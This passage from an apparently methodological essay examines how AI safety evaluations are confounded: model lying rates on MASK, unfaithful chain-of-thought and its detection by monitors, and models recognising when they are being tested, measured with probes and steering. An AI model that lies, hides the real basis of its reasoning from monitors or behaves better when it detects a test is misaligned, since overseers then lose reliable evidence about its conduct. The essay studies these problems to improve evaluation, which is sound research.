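Part of the negative correlation arises because ignorance improves a model's honesty score on MASK. A model with no consistent belief about a proposition can't lie about it. The table shows the effect in the Qwen2.5 family. The last column, calculated from the published rates, is the share of lies among the examples where the model either lied or was honest.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Honest | Lied | Neither | Lies as a share of honest and lying |
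|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.8% | 15.9% | 15.4% | 68.7% | 49% |
| 1.5 billion | 28.8% | 25.7% | 26.9% | 47.4% | 51% |
| 3 billion | 46.8% | 30.7% | 33.8% | 35.5% | 52% |
| 7 billion | 51.6% | 28.9% | 39.0% | 32.1% | 57% |
| 14 billion | 64.4% | 26.5% | 47.7% | 25.8% | 64% |
| 32 billion | 63.7% | 28.7% | 43.9% | 27.4% | 60% |
| 72 billion | 66.0% | 23.2% | 49.2% | 27.6% | 68% |

The smallest model has the best honesty score in the family, 84.6%, although it was explicitly honest less often than any other. From the smallest model to the largest, the lying rate more than triples, but the share in the last column rises only from 49% to 68%. This correction is rough because it excludes evasions as well as missing beliefs.

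The 49% may not reflect lying either. A model that answers a yes-or-no question at random will contradict its stated belief half the time. When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a lie if any run contained one, the smallest model's lying rate rose from 15.4% to 41.1%, while the largest model's rose only from 49.2% to 61.9%. The small model's statements evidently changed a lot between runs.

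Ren and colleagues addressed this problem by recalculating the results without the examples on which a model had no belief. The correlation between compute and honesty weakened but stayed negative, and in the ten-run version it disappeared. MASK therefore provides some evidence that larger models are less honest than smaller ones, and stronger evidence that they are no more honest.

Leaving out these examples also biases the comparison, because it selects on a consequence of capability. Larger models pass the consistency checks more often, so each model is scored on a different set of questions. Suppose a test has 50 famous facts and 50 obscure ones, and two models are equally dishonest. Each lies about 30% of the famous facts it knows and 60% of the obscure ones. The large model knows all 100 facts and lies about 45% of them. The small model knows only the famous ones, so it lies on 15%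 of the test. Dropping the facts the small model doesn't know raises its rate to 30%, which only shrinks the false gap between the models from 30 percentage points to 15.

Comparing the two models only on facts that both know would give 30% for each. With a larger panel of models, fixed effects for the propositions would make the same correction. But a comparison with a weak model would then cover only what the weak model knows, and people may care more about lies on subjects where they can't easily check the answer.

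Dropping the no-belief examples did strengthen the correlation between MASK's lying rate and another measure of honesty. Ren and colleagues estimated how strongly each model prefers honest outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet, to dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models with a stronger preference for honesty lied less, with a correlation of −0.519 before the examples were dropped.

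MASK's lying rate has not yet been shown to agree with a second measure of dishonesty. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) measured how often models fake compliance with a harmful request by giving an answer that looks useful but is deliberately wrong. Across nine models, this rate correlated at −0.27 with MASK's lying rate, which the paper interprets as a sign that the two tests measure distinct traits. But with so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.79 to 0.48, so the result is also compatible with a moderate positive correlation.

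Some developers now publish two versions of the MASK score. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives a normalised honesty score beside the ordinary one. It reports honesty of around 45% for the developer's own model and most of the other models tested, and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Also publishing the share of examples where the model has no belief would let readers judge how much of a difference in honesty comes from a difference in knowledge.

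### Why a knowledgeable model looks unfaithful

Many models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. The chain is *faithful* if those steps produced the answer. Developers and auditors read these chains to detect misbehaviour, and an unfaithful chain could mislead them. Nobody can observe the model's real reasoning directly, so researchers use proxies for faithfulness too.

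In 2023, Lanham and colleagues proposed asking a model the same multiple-choice questions with and without a chain of thought and counting how often the answer stays the same:

$$\text{unfaithfulness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{answer}_i \text{ with reasoning} = \text{answer}_i \text{ without reasoning}\big]$$

They argued that if the answer doesn't change, the model didn't need the reasoning and probably wrote it after settling on the answer. In the one family of models they tested, unfaithfulness fell as models grew to 13 billion parameters and then rose again. They concluded that only models within a certain range of capability seem to reason faithfully on a given task.

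But a model's two attempts at a question also match when both are right. Suppose a strong model gets 90% of four-option questions right without reasoning and 95% with it, while a weaker model gets 30% and 60%. If the attempts are independent and the errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, the strong model gives the same answer with and without reasoning 86% of the time, and the weaker one 27%. The strong model looks three times as unfaithful even if both models work through every step they write.

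Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment on three older families of open models, including Llama 2. They found a similar pattern in some of these families, but noticed that very weak models looked unfaithful because they tended to choose the same letter whatever the question was, with or without reasoning. To correct for this, they shuffled the answer options, asked again without reasoning, and divided the unfaithfulness score by the share of questions on which the model chose the same letter as before.

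Accuracy accounted for only 2.5% of the variance in unfaithfulness before the correction, but 74% after it (a correlation of 0.86). Bentham and colleagues therefore doubted that the metric measures faithfulness at all. They suggested that larger models may already hold the knowledge from the written reasoning in their weights, so they can answer correctly without it.

Some of the 74% follows from the correction itself. With four options, shuffling leaves the right answer under its old letter about a quarter of the time. Three imaginary models show what the division does:

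| Model | Same answer with and without reasoning | Same letter after shuffling | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Always knows the answer | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4 |

The normalised score thus rises with knowledge regardless of how the model reasons, which makes it a poor measure of faithfulness. The original metric's low R-squared is not evidence in its favour either. Letter bias raises the scores of weak models and knowledge raises the scores of strong ones, so a linear fit shows little correlation with accuracy even though both influences are unrelated to faithfulness.

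If already knowing the answer makes a model more likely to invent its reasoning afterwards, then knowledge is a cause of unfaithfulness, and adjusting for it would remove part of what the evaluator wants to measure. The metric can't show whether this is the case, because it gives the same score to a model that knows the answer and rationalises it as to one that knows the answer and checks it step by step. Distinguishing the two requires labelling each chain of reasoning independently of the metric.

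### Human labels for individual chains

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains such labels for over 1,000 chains that four models produced on questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts labelled each chain independently, discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve. They looked for two faults. In *post-hoc reasoning*, the steps justify an answer that the model had already settled on. In a *spurious chain*, the steps seem coherent but don't connect the question to the answer.

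The experts worked from visible signs such as skipped steps or one-sided explanations, so their labels are a proxy for what happened inside the model. Their final agreement was high (a kappa of 0.81 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect), partly because of the discussion. But the labels show that a more accurate model can be less faithful. On one set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B was right more often than Llama-3.1-8B (88.6% against 75.3%) but had a higher share of unfaithful reasoning chains (26% against 22%).

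*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) used a later release of these labels to test whether automatic metrics detect unfaithful chains or merely wrong answers. It measured detection by AUROC (the same as AUC), the chance that an unfaithful chain gets a higher suspicion score than a faithful one, with ties counting as half.

The baseline for the metrics was a rule that labels a chain unfaithful if its answer is wrong. The rule doesn't take the reasoning into account, and an auditor would need an answer key to use it. It reached an AUROC of 0.696 on the 633 chains with scores on every metric. The best purpose-built metric reached 0.651, a difference that could be due to chance. Several others were clearly worse than the rule.

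### Scoring right and wrong answers separately

The labels explain how a rule that never looks at the reasoning can do so well. Of 1,303 labelled chains, 340 are unfaithful, and 233 of those (69%) end in a wrong answer. Only 281 of the 963 faithful chains (29%) do. Pairing every unfaithful chain with every faithful one gives four kinds of comparison:

| Unfaithful chain's answer | Faithful chain's answer | Share of pairs | Verdict of the wrong-answer rule |
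|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 48.5% | Right order |
| Correct | Wrong | 9.2% | Reversed order |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20.0% | Tie |
| Correct | Correct | 22.3% | Tie |

The AUROC is 0.485 plus half of 0.423, or 0.70. More than half of all pairs compare a correct answer with an incorrect one, so a metric can get a fairly good pooled score just by responding to errors.

*Stratifying* removes these pairs by dividing the chains according to whether the answer is correct and calculating a separate AUROC for each group. This is matching with two bands. Correctness is constant within each band, so the wrong-answer rule's AUROC falls to 0.5 in both.

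| Signal | All 633 chains | 270 wrong answers | 363 correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | 0.696 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect of removing steps (reversed) | 0.651 | 0.530 | 0.667 |
| Changes of answer between steps (reversed) | 0.626 | 0.481 | 0.659 |
| Number of steps without logical support | 0.569 | 0.541 | 0.626 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.547 | 0.622 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.771 | 0.635 | 0.832 |

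Three of the purpose-built metrics have some ability to separate genuine reasoning from rationalisation on correct answers (AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.67), but none is detectably better than chance on wrong answers. An auditor who has found a mistake would therefore learn almost nothing from them about whether the reasoning reflects an honest error. Angdembay and colleagues don't rule out a modest ability on wrong answers, since the interval for the step-removal metric extends to an AUROC of 0.598.

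The pooled figure of 0.651 for step removal does not show this difference, because a metric that worked moderately well in every group could produce the same figure. Whether a pooled score transfers to another model also depends on that model's error rate, because a different error rate changes the mix of pairs even if the metric performs the same within each group.

The prompted judge, which saw the question and the chain but not the correct answer, was the only method to beat the wrong-answer rule. On all 1,303 chains, its AUROC was 0.830 for correct answers and 0.679 for wrong ones. Pooling chains from four models raised even the second figure. Calculated separately for each model's chains, the judge's AUROC on wrong answers was only 0.60 to 0.66. Angdembay and colleagues used a single prompt and an old, small judge model, so a current one might well do better.

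Length explains another of the results. Chains with more steps also have more unsupported steps, and on all the correct answers, counting the steps worked about as well as checking them for support (0.620 against 0.622). The fraction of steps without support, which isn't affected by length in the same way, was no better than chance. The step-removal metric passed this check, since adjusting for length lowered its AUROC on correct answers only from 0.667 to 0.643.

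### How far to trust the split

The annotators probably knew which answers were correct, and may have been more willing to call a chain unfaithful when its answer was wrong. Angdembay and colleagues accept that the 69% and the 0.696 may partly reflect how the chains were annotated. The counts also changed between releases. In the counts Shen and colleagues published, 204 of 389 unfaithful chains (52%) ended in wrong answers, and the same calculation as above gives the wrong-answer rule an AUROC of only about 0.64. The older labels are no longer public, so nobody can check whether the stratified results would hold for them.

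Stratifying by correctness, such as by comparing only wrong answers, may distort the relation between the metrics and faithfulness, because bad reasoning can cause wrong answers and correctness is therefore partly a consequence of the reasoning being studied. An auditor who knows whether an answer is right can still use the separate scores to judge how informative a metric is, but the scores are less suited to estimating how faithfulness affects the metric.

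The documentation for the data's labels also reversed the codes for correct and incorrect answers, so an analyst who relied on it would have attributed each group's results to the other. Angdembay and colleagues found the mismatch by comparing the codes with the stored answers, and the maintainers have since corrected the documentation.

### When the metric points the wrong way

The step-removal metric, marked "reversed" in the table, failed in a more basic way. It deletes each step in turn and measures how much the probability of the final answer changes. A large change is supposed to show that the answer depended on the written steps, and so that the chain is faithful. Used that way, the metric had an AUROC of 0.349, worse than guessing. It beats chance only if the evaluator treats a large change as a sign of unfaithfulness, a choice Angdembay and colleagues made after seeing the data.

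Their explanation resembles the problem with the 2023 proxy. Deleting a step changes little when a model has solved the problem, because it can fill in the step and reach the same answer, but a model that is rationalising an answer it couldn't derive may be unable to do this. Among chains with correct answers, the average change was 0.230 for faithful chains and 0.405 for unfaithful ones. Faithful chains with wrong answers averaged 0.371, much closer to the unfaithful ones.

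Angdembay and colleagues checked this without human labels. They took problems that a model had got wrong and asked them again with a hint pointing to the right answer. They kept the reasoning chains in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint, and compared them with chains for problems it had solved unaided. All of these chains end in a correct answer, so correctness can't separate the two groups. The metric, used in its intended direction, scored 0.389 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.251 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

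This test held correctness constant but not difficulty. The genuine chains all come from problems the model could solve, where it would be good at filling in missing steps. So Angdembay and colleagues treat the test as support for their explanation, but not as fully independent evidence that the metric is reversed.

They also tried an easier way of making unfaithful examples, by giving a model the right answer and telling it to write a convincing derivation. Probes learned to recognise these derivations in all seven models tested. But the probes trained on Llama's derivations did no better than chance on the human-labelled chains, with an average AUROC of 0.43 on wrong answers and 0.56 on correct ones. Probes trained on Llama's hint examples did somewhat better on wrong answers, at 0.62, though the equivalent probes for Qwen did not. The examples that were easiest to produce and classify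 were a poor substitute for the human-labelled ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly notes that the "ground truth" in other tests of faithfulness metrics remains tied to particular tasks and ways of constructing examples.

### Measures that don't need the answer key

Hints can also test faithfulness directly. The evaluator adds a hint to a question, keeps the cases where it changes the model's answer, and checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. The score doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did.

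Accuracy can still affect the faithfulness score through the choice of cases. A model that is sure of an answer won't change it because of a hint, so the test covers mainly questions that the model finds hard, and these differ from model to model. Two models could also have different overall rates simply because different types of hint worked on them, since models acknowledged 35.5% of hints that appealed to consistency but 53.9% of hints that gave a user's opinion. Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 chains gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

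*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses another method that doesn't need an answer key. A second model tries to predict how the first will answer a related question, with and without seeing the first model's explanation. The explanation scores well if it improves the predictions. The predictions only have to match the first model's answers, so a mistaken model can score well by explaining the reasoning behind its mistake.

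In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) present the measure that deals most directly with knowledgeable models. They study *monitorability*, or how well someone reading the chain of thought can predict a property of the model's behaviour, such as what influenced its answer. In one task, a model diagnoses thyroid conditions from patient records, and they check whether its reasoning mentions the facts that affected the diagnosis.

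They start by removing one fact, such as the patient's sex, and measuring how often the model still gives the correct diagnosis. With p₁ as the rate of correct diagnoses when the fact is present and p₀ as the rate when it is absent, at least a share

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

of the correct diagnoses must have depended on the fact. The monitorability score is the share of correct diagnoses whose reasoning cites the fact as an influence, divided by R and capped at 1. If the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, R is 0.2. If only 5% of the correct diagnoses cite the fact, the score is 0.25.

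Bürger and colleagues then calculate a stricter version that includes only cases where the model gives the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time when forced to answer without reasoning. In these cases, the model can't have worked out the answer first and written the reasoning afterwards. All the counted responses are also correct, so accuracy doesn't vary among them. The stricter version therefore controls for both influences that undermined the earlier metrics.

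The failures remained in these cases. In Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a record field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never mentioned either. When Bürger and colleagues inserted each fact at the point where the model had settled on an answer, sex produced only 7% of its full effect and the thyroxine field only 14%. This suggests that the facts mostly affected the diagnosis through the reasoning, even though they were rarely mentioned there.

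The strict score is better for showing that a particular model's reasoning omits something than for ranking models. It excludes cases that a model answers without reasoning. A stronger model will answer more cases this way, so it is scored on a different and probably harder set than a weaker model. A model could also get a perfect score by citing every fact in the record, because the score doesn't penalize falsely claiming that a fact had an influence. The tests covered harmless tasks and models of up to 31 billion parameters, partly because sampling up to 2,000 chains for each case and condition takes a lot of compute.

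A fair comparison of models' monitorability would require them to rely on the same information to a similar degree. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) tries to achieve this by fine-tuning all its models to use hints. The models had originally relied on hints at very different rates, which could have confounded the comparison. After fine-tuning, every model answered more than 90% of the hinted questions correctly. This makes the comparison fairer, but the results then apply to models trained to follow hints, whose reasoning may differ from that of the originals.

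## Measuring whether a model knows it is being tested

Nearly every safety score discussed so far comes from a test, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. *Evaluation awareness* is the ability to tell tests from ordinary use, whether or not the model acts on it. It could distort any score based on behaviour, so evaluators would like to measure it and adjust for it. But the measures have confounders too, and they can disagree. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of tests and Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5%. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0%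 for Opus 4.5.

Test awareness is a confounder when a safety benchmark is validated against another safety test. Suppose awareness correlates at 0.7 with each of them, because models that recognise tests behave well in both. The two results will then correlate at 0.49 even if they have nothing else in common. When the benchmark is validated against conduct in ordinary use, awareness raises the benchmark score without improving the conduct. The benchmark then predicts conduct less well and overstates the safety of the most aware models.

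### Asking the model

The obvious measure is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts. All the models did fairly well, with AUCs from 0.76 to 0.89.

The result also depends on which model wrote the transcripts. Li and colleagues took ordinary-use transcripts from six models and had each of the six judge transcripts from all six. Every judge found those by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. On a scale from 0 (ordinary use) to 1 (test), Claude Opus transcripts averaged 0.410, GPT transcripts 0.527 and Gemini transcripts 0.603. Which model generated a transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores. An evaluator who collects ordinary-use transcripts mainly from Gemini will therefore find models less aware of being tested than one who collects them from Claude.

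Having the judge rewrite up to the last nine messages of each conversation did not solve the problem, since the original generator still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variance. Li and colleagues recommend using transcripts from the judge's own model family. Where these are unavailable, they standardise the scores within each generator family and conversation type. Because some of these groups are small, they give the standardised score a weight of only 10%, so the adjustment removes at most part of the bias.

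Asking a model whether it is being tested can also mislead, because the question raises a possibility the model may not have considered while working, and because the model may answer dishonestly. Probes avoid both problems by reading the model's activations instead.

### Building a probe from contrasting prompts

A language model represents each word fragment as a long list of numbers, its activations, and revises the list at each of several dozen layers. To find a direction associated with evaluation, researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in whether they announce a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, use 16 pairs, with wording such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" in one prompt and "You are talking to a real user" in the other. At a given layer, let a(x) be the activations at the last word fragment of prompt x. The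 probe direction is the average difference across the n pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[a(x_i^{\text{test}}) - a(x_i^{\text{use}})\big]$$

The probe score of a new prompt is the projection of its activations onto this direction, a(x)·v ÷ ‖v‖. A high score means the prompt resembles the ones that announced a test.

The direction contains everything that differs between the two sets of prompts. Suppose a model has only two activations. The first rises when the model takes a prompt for a test, and the second rises when the prompt has answer options. If the test prompts all have options and average (1, 3), while the ordinary prompts average (0, 0), the direction is (1, 3), or about (0.32, 0.95) when scaled to length 1. An ordinary request with answer options, at (0, 3), scores 2.85. A test question without options that the model recognises as a test, at (1, 0), scores 0.32. The probe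 would therefore rank the ordinary request above the test question, even though it separates its own training prompts perfectly.

### Crossing context with format

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) checked whether real probes make this mistake. The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four sets of prompts, one for each combination of context and format.

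| | Test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT requests that another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote as benchmark questions |
| Free-form | Opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about dialogues | Requests from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots |

The standard probe was a logistic regression trained, as in earlier work, to separate the benchmark questions from the ShareGPT requests. Devbunova matched the two sets for length because the benchmark questions were typically more than twice as long. A second probe was trained on all four sets, so that format no longer indicated context. The table shows the share of each set that each probe labelled "evaluation".

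| Probe | Benchmark questions | Dialogue openings | ShareGPT requests | Rewritten ShareGPT requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Trained on all four sets | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's labels followed the format in all four columns. The probe still labelled almost all of the ShareGPT requests as ordinary use after they were rewritten in a formal academic tone with the same structure, so it was responding to structure rather than tone. The first rewrites sometimes included a filled-in answer. When Devbunova removed those answers, the share of multiple-choice rewrites labelled "evaluation" rose from 55–70% to 94–95%.

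Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned to recognise the context, which is possible, but the design allows simpler explanations. Both sets of ordinary prompts come from ShareGPT and neither set of test prompts does, so a probe could reach these figures by learning what ShareGPT users tend to ask about. It could also learn to recognise DeepSeek's wording, since DeepSeek wrote all the ordinary prompts in benchmark format and none of the real benchmark questions. The dialogue openings are easy to spot too, because they are shorter than the other prompts and may not ask for anything when cut from their dialogues.

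The reported accuracy can't settle this, because the held-out prompts came from the same four sets as the training prompts. A stricter check would use new sources, such as ordinary requests from WildChat and questions from an unfamiliar benchmark. The study comes closest to this with 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and both probes labelled all of them as ordinary use. Perhaps Llama does not recognise these prompts as tests, or perhaps the second probe learned only the sources it was trained on. Finding out which would require a separate record of whether Llama recognised the prompts as tests.

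### One set of tasks in 36 framings

A cleaner design keeps the task identical and changes only the introduction, which describes either a test or ordinary use. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six introductions of each kind and placed them before the same tasks. Each of the 36 pairs of a test introduction and an ordinary-use introduction, called a framing here, gives one probe direction per model.

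Noël scored the directions on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which labels each prompt as coming from testing or deployment. The score, also used in earlier studies, is the largest distance between the AUC and 0.5 at any layer. A score of 0.20 means the AUC at the best layer was 0.70 or 0.30.

The main examples use the same four Qwen2.5 models and the same description of a test, in which human supervisors watch the session for unexpected behaviour. The examples differ only in how they describe ordinary use.

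| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private chat with an ordinary person | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who happened to choose the agent description would report that larger models are more aware of being tested, while one who chose the private chat would report that they are less aware. Across all 36 framings, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

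Correlations across four models are usually too noisy to interpret, and even 0.94 is not statistically significant. Noël therefore split the 400 prompts in half at random and compared the slopes from the two halves. They agreed well, with an estimated reliability of 0.87 for the full set. The slopes are thus stable for these four models, but this doesn't show that any of them holds for model size in general. Two other families also had both positive and negative correlations, ranging from −0.62 to almost +1 across six Qwen3 models and from −0.84 to almost +1 across four OLMo-2 models. Slopes were positive for 67% of the framings in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2.

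The directions also depend on the framing. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Two directions built from the same framing with different tasks had a similarity of 0.9995, while pairs built from different framings averaged 0.37.

### Why more test items cannot repair the score

*Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, deals with measurements that depend on several choices. It treats each choice, such as the framing or the test items, as a *facet* and estimates how much variance each facet and each combination contributes, whereas ordinary reliability analysis puts all error into one term.

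In the Qwen2.5 models, differences between the models account for 0.8% of the variance in the probe score. Some of the rest does no harm to a comparison, because a framing that raises every model's score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. The damage comes from interactions, in which a framing raises some models' scores more than others. If an evaluator averages over k framings and n blocks of items, the reliability of the differences between models is

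$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{m}}{\sigma^2_{m} + \sigma^2_{mf}/k + \sigma^2_{mi}/n + \sigma^2_{r}/(kn)}$$

Here σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mf is the variance from the interaction of model and framing, σ²_mi is the variance from the interaction of model and items, and σ²_r is the residual variance. Adding items reduces only the terms divided by n. Noël's results imply that σ²_mf is about 46 times as large as σ²_m, and σ²_mi about 3.4 times as large.

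With one framing and four blocks of items, the reliability is 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 1 ÷ (1 + 46), or 0.021. With the same four blocks and unlimited framings, it would be 1 ÷ (1 + 3.4/4), or 0.54. In the table above, the 0.5B model scores higher than the 7B model under the private-chat description and lower under the agent description. Thousands more items would make all four scores more precise, but the order of the models would still depend on the description.

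Noël estimates that an evaluator would need about nine framings to reach the conventional standard of 0.80, on the generous assumption that models differ as much as the published scores suggest. The estimate for OLMo-2 is ten, without that assumption. When the two halves of each framing are analyzed separately, the requirement is 56 descriptions of a test. All these estimates are rough and come from a handful of models. Differences between models accounted for 3.2% of the variance for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2, so the 0.8% figure does not hold generally. In every family, however, the interaction of model and framing accounted for more of the variance than differences between models did.

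Choices that researchers rarely report also matter. Noël wrote 12 versions of the analysis that all fit one published description but differed in details such as which layers to include and whether to shorten long prompts. The choice of version explained 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source. At one point, changing how a file encoded its line breaks reversed the sign of a main result.

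### A direction with no information about evaluation

A probe score also needs a baseline above 0. The score uses the best of 24 to 36 layers and counts an AUC below 0.5 as favourably as one above it, so even a meaningless direction can look informative by chance.

Noël measured the baseline with *control directions*. An earlier study by Archit Manek built its probes from questions that each appeared with an "evaluation" answer and a "deployment" answer. Each probe's direction was the average difference between the activations for the two answers. To make a control, Noël reversed the difference for a random selection of the questions before averaging. The prompts, layers and scoring stayed the same, but the direction no longer had any consistent connection with evaluation.

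These controls reached 70% to 116% of the published scores for four Qwen2.5 models. For the 7B model, Manek's score was 0.190, while the controls averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on which of two prompt layouts Noël used. Manek's published code contains both layouts and does not record which one produced the results. One model scored clearly higher than its controls under the first layout and two others did under the second, but none did under both.

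The 400 prompts used for scoring explain much of this result. The test prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions, and the others are requests from real users. A classifier that only counted words told them apart with an AUC of 0.993, relying on words such as "choices" for the tests and "write" for the requests. Almost any direction that responds to format will separate them to some extent. Devbunova found the same confounding in the training prompts, and here it affects the prompts meant to check the probe. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the models know they are being tested, though this doesn't show that the models are unaware of it.

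### Two scaling results with opposite signs

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that probe scores rise with size across 15 models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, with a correlation of +0.60. They proposed using the trend to forecast the awareness of future models. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found no such trend in 11 models. The AUC fell from 0.756 to 0.660 and then 0.586 as Gemma 2 models grew from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and it rose and fell irregularly in Qwen2.5. Across all 11 models, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.55 between AUC and log size, which is not quite statistically significant.

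Noël attributes the disagreement to framing, because both correlations lie within the range that the 36 framings produced. This shows that framing could produce such a disagreement, but not that it did. Both studies took their contrasting questions from the same collection of 203 and scored their probes on the same 400 prompts, but they tested different models and may have laid out the prompts differently. Layout can matter, since Chaudhary and colleagues found that changing the chat template, the text that marks whose turn it is, substantially changed the score of one 20-billion-parameter model.

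The choice of models is at least as good an explanation. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded the Qwen family, partly because its scores did not rise with size, and suspected that the models had seen benchmark data in training. Manek tested whether the 400 prompts had been memorised and found no sign of it. Under Noël's framings, the smaller Qwen2.5 models outscored the larger ones in exactly half the cases. A checkpoint that had memorised the data should score high under every framing, so varying the framing would have tested the suspicion better than dropping the family.

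The positive result has held up better so far. When Noël subtracted the score that a search for the best layer would produce by chance, the correlation fell only from +0.60 to +0.56. Nobody has yet run the more demanding check, a comparison with control directions, on these 15 models. Noël also found that two of the released score files appear to have their rows and columns swapped, and that correcting them would change the sign of a published relationship.

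Manek also asked each model directly whether each of the same 400 prompts came from a test, so the probe results can be compared with the models' own answers. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest probe AUC, 0.873, but answered correctly only 50.8% of the time. Across the 11 models, the two measures correlate at about −0.09. Most models answered at close to chance level, which left little variation to correlate, but these results give no evidence that the probe and the question measure the same ability.

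### Whether awareness can be partialled out

Error in a probe score weakens the adjustment just as error in a capability score does. The two safety tests at the start of this section correlated at 0.49 only because each correlated at 0.7 with awareness. The table shows how much of that correlation remains after adjusting for probe scores of different reliability.

| Reliability of the probe score | Remaining partial correlation |
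|---|---|
| 0.018 (Qwen2.5, one framing) | 0.485 |
| 0.26 (OLMo-2, one framing) | 0.41 |
| 0.54 (Qwen2.5, unlimited framings) | 0.31 |
| 0.80 (conventional standard) | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0 |

An evaluator who measures evaluation awareness with only one framing could report having controlled for it when the adjustment had done almost nothing. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the reliable part of the score is awareness. A probe could instead consistently measure how sharply a model's activations distinguish multiple-choice questions from conversation. Averaging over more framings would make that measurement more reliable, but it still wouldn't measure awareness.

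An evaluator might instead compare a single model's behaviour on prompts it recognised as tests with its behaviour on the rest. This requires a probe that works on individual prompts. Heidari and colleagues compared probe scores with a judge's ratings of whether replies from six models expressed awareness of being tested. No layer in any model gave a correlation above 0.19 in absolute value, and random directions correlated about as strongly. But the judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of the replies, so the ratings had little variation for the probes to predict.

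To create a more informative label, Donnelly and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it believed it was being tested, and not to mention testing in its written reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from activations, using directions taken from the original model. Four directions built from contrasting prompts had median AUCs of only 0.45 to 0.56 across four sets of prompts. One direction reached 0.93 on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, but the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign there with an AUC of 0.97.

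The sign is also a proxy. It appeared mostly on prompts that look like exam questions, and it did not match the cases where the original model wrote that a request seemed designed to test its intentions. A probe could therefore miss the sign and still detect that other kind of recognition. But no probe built from contrasts yet has a track record that justifies using it to sort prompts.

Even a perfect measure of test awareness would leave a causal question about how to adjust for it. Training that exposes a model to many evaluations may raise its awareness, which then raises its safety score. Awareness is then a mediator, but the evaluator still wants to remove its contribution because it won't carry over to ordinary use. However, more capable models also recognise tests better, so adjusting for awareness may remove some of the effect of capability.

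Until better measures exist, evaluators can limit what they claim from a test score instead of adjusting the score. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recommends this because a test can still be informative when the model recognises it. For example, a refusal rate of 95% would describe the model's behaviour under test conditions, and a claim about its behaviour in use would need separate evidence.

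### Changing awareness instead of adjusting for it

An experiment can avoid the need to measure how aware each model is. The evaluator runs the same model on the same prompts several times and changes its activations while it answers, a technique called *steering*:

1. Run the model unchanged and record its safety score.
2. Add a multiple of the probe direction to the activations, pushing them towards ordinary use, and record the score again.
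3. Push the activations towards a test in the same way.
4. Add a random direction of the same length, to see how much any disturbance of that size changes the score.

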